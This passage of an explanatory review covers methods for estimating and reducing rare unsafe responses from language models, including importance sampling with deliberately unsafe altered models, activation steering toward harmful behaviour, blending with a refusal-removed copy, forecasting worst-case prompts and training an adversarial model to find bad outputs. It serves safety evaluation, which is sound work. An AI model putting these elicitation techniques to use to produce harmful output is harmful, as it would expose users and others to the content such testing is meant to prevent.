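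The weights here are used only to calculate the average, not to choose which response a user receives, so the original model's risk is still 0.01%. Giving users the altered model's responses would raise the risk to 50%.

A poorly chosen altered model can make a risk look smaller than it is. Suppose it returns B 49.9% of the time but A only 0.1% of the time. In 90% of tests with 100 draws, A never appears and the estimate is about 0.001%, a tenth of the true risk. When A appears once, the estimate is about 0.09%. The estimate is still correct on average, but a developer who runs the test once will probably get a figure that is much too low.

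In 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) estimated how often small language models, run at temperature zero on random text, would output a particular token. The true rates were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling was more accurate than fitting a curve to the model's internal values and extrapolating, but it has to find at least one input that triggers the output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no such input and returns an estimate of zero.

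One proposed method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If one in ten samples passes an easy threshold, and one in ten of those passes a harder one, six such stages reach a probability of 1 in a million, though no single stage is rare. This method was less biased than the best extrapolation method. But the extrapolation method tended to overestimate, which made it the better choice when underestimates were much worse than overestimates, so it might be a reasonable choice for safety testing.

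### Deliberately unsafe versions of a model

For whole responses, the altered model has to produce unsafe outputs while still writing much like the original. Angell and colleagues steer the original model by averaging its internal activity separately on harmful and harmless examples, then adding a multiple of the difference to its activity as it writes. To stay close to the original, they can mix the two models' token probabilities or return to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings that bring the altered model closest to an ideal model that would produce only the original's harmful responses, in their original proportions.

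The method's estimates from 1,000 draws per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain draws. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer draws than plain sampling, and could estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 draws. But 10,000 plain draws cannot confirm estimates much below 1 in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests with no harmful response in the plain draws. The lowest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, are therefore unconfirmed. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

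Pernice and Aranguri report a larger saving in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). A rollout is one sampled response. They start with a small model, Qwen 3 4B, and a copy modified to remove its tendency to refuse. They blend the two models' raw token scores in varying proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original model, so they extend the line to estimate the original's rate. For example, if a blend with 60% of the original complies 10% of the time and one with 80% complies 1% of the time, the line predicts 0.1% for the original.

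The thirtyfold saving is for sorting requests, not for predicting rates accurately. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row and tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method sorted these as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses. It also beat importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling drew directly from the altered copy, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use. Unlike importance sampling, their method isn't guaranteed to be right on average, because the line may not stay straight. They tested it on only one model.

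### Forecasts for new prompts

Developers cannot measure every prompt in advance, so they also have to predict the risk of untested prompts. Jones and colleagues predict the risk of the worst prompt in a large deployment. They measure the chance of a harmful response to each of several hundred test prompts and take the ten highest values. After a suitable transformation, these values lie close to a straight line when plotted against the rarity of such prompts, and extending the line predicts the risk of the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these tests used the probability of a fixed harmful sentence or keyword instead of the full range of harmful answers.

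The forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often prompts make twelve models use excessive resources and found that the rates varied substantially with both the choice of prompts and the model.

Davidov and colleagues study time-to-unsafe-sampling, the number of draws up to and including the first unsafe response. For a new prompt, their method gives a lower bound on this number that should hold 90% of the time. If draws were independent and each had a known 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, the ideal bound would be 1,054 draws.

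Most waits are too long to observe, which is the main difficulty. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while many patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues borrow their statistical methods. They first train a model to predict waits from the text of a prompt. On a separate set of prompts, they then count how often an unsafe response appears before the predicted bound, and adjust the bounds until this happens at most 10% of the time. To save computing, they sample some prompts up to their predicted bound and skip others. They again reweight for measurement, so a prompt that had a one-in-four chance of being sampled counts four times.

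The test of the method used 99,442 sentence openings, for which a small Llama model generated about 30 million completions. An automatic classifier labelled these for toxicity. The bounds held for close to 90% of prompts. The method does not require repeated draws for one prompt to be independent. In principle, it could therefore cover a user who revises a prompt after each refusal, if the calibration data came from the same kind of interaction.

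Davidov and colleagues suggest using the bounds to set usage limits. At the 90% level, however, up to one prompt in ten could still produce an unsafe response before reaching its limit. The guarantee is also an average over prompts, so it may fail for those predicted to go longest before an unsafe response, the ones a developer would be most inclined to trust.

### From measuring a risk to training it down

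The same kind of sampling can supply training examples. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes the low-scoring ones less likely. Training can penalise a bad response directly only after the model has produced it. If the probability of an unsafe response is 1 in 10,000, one pass through 20,000 prompts yields about two unsafe examples, and progress slows as they become rarer.

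Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with RePULSe, a method that trains a second model to find the first one's bad responses. The second model's target distribution weights each response's current probability under the first model by e^(−βr), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly low rewards count. If safe responses had a reward of 1, unsafe ones a reward of −1, and β were 5, these weights would raise the probability of an unsafe response from 0.01% to 69%. RePULSe corrects the second model's samples with importance weights, then trains the first model to make those responses less likely, alongside the usual training for high reward. As the first model changes, the second continues to be trained to find the bad responses that remain.

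In a small demonstration, the researchers trained DistilGPT2 on a single prompt with two-token answers so that they could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Ordinary reinforcement learning soon stopped reducing that probability much, while RePULSe reduced it much further with nearly the same average reward. They also trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts. RePULSe generally achieved a better balance between average reward and the rate of bad responses, even though the computation needed for its second model left it with half as many training updates. It also appeared to resist an automated attack better, but that test used only ten prompts.

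In the larger tests, a response counted as bad if it scored below a threshold on the same reward model used for training, so the models may have learned to avoid low scores while still writing harmful text that the reward model fails to detect. Each evaluation of the larger model used 10,000 responses, so by the rule of three, even a test with no bad responses could not have shown a rate below 0.03%. Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method on large models, where bad responses may be so rare at the start that the second model has little to learn from. They also warn that the second model is in effect trained to be harmful, so a capable one could do serious damage if someone stole or released it.
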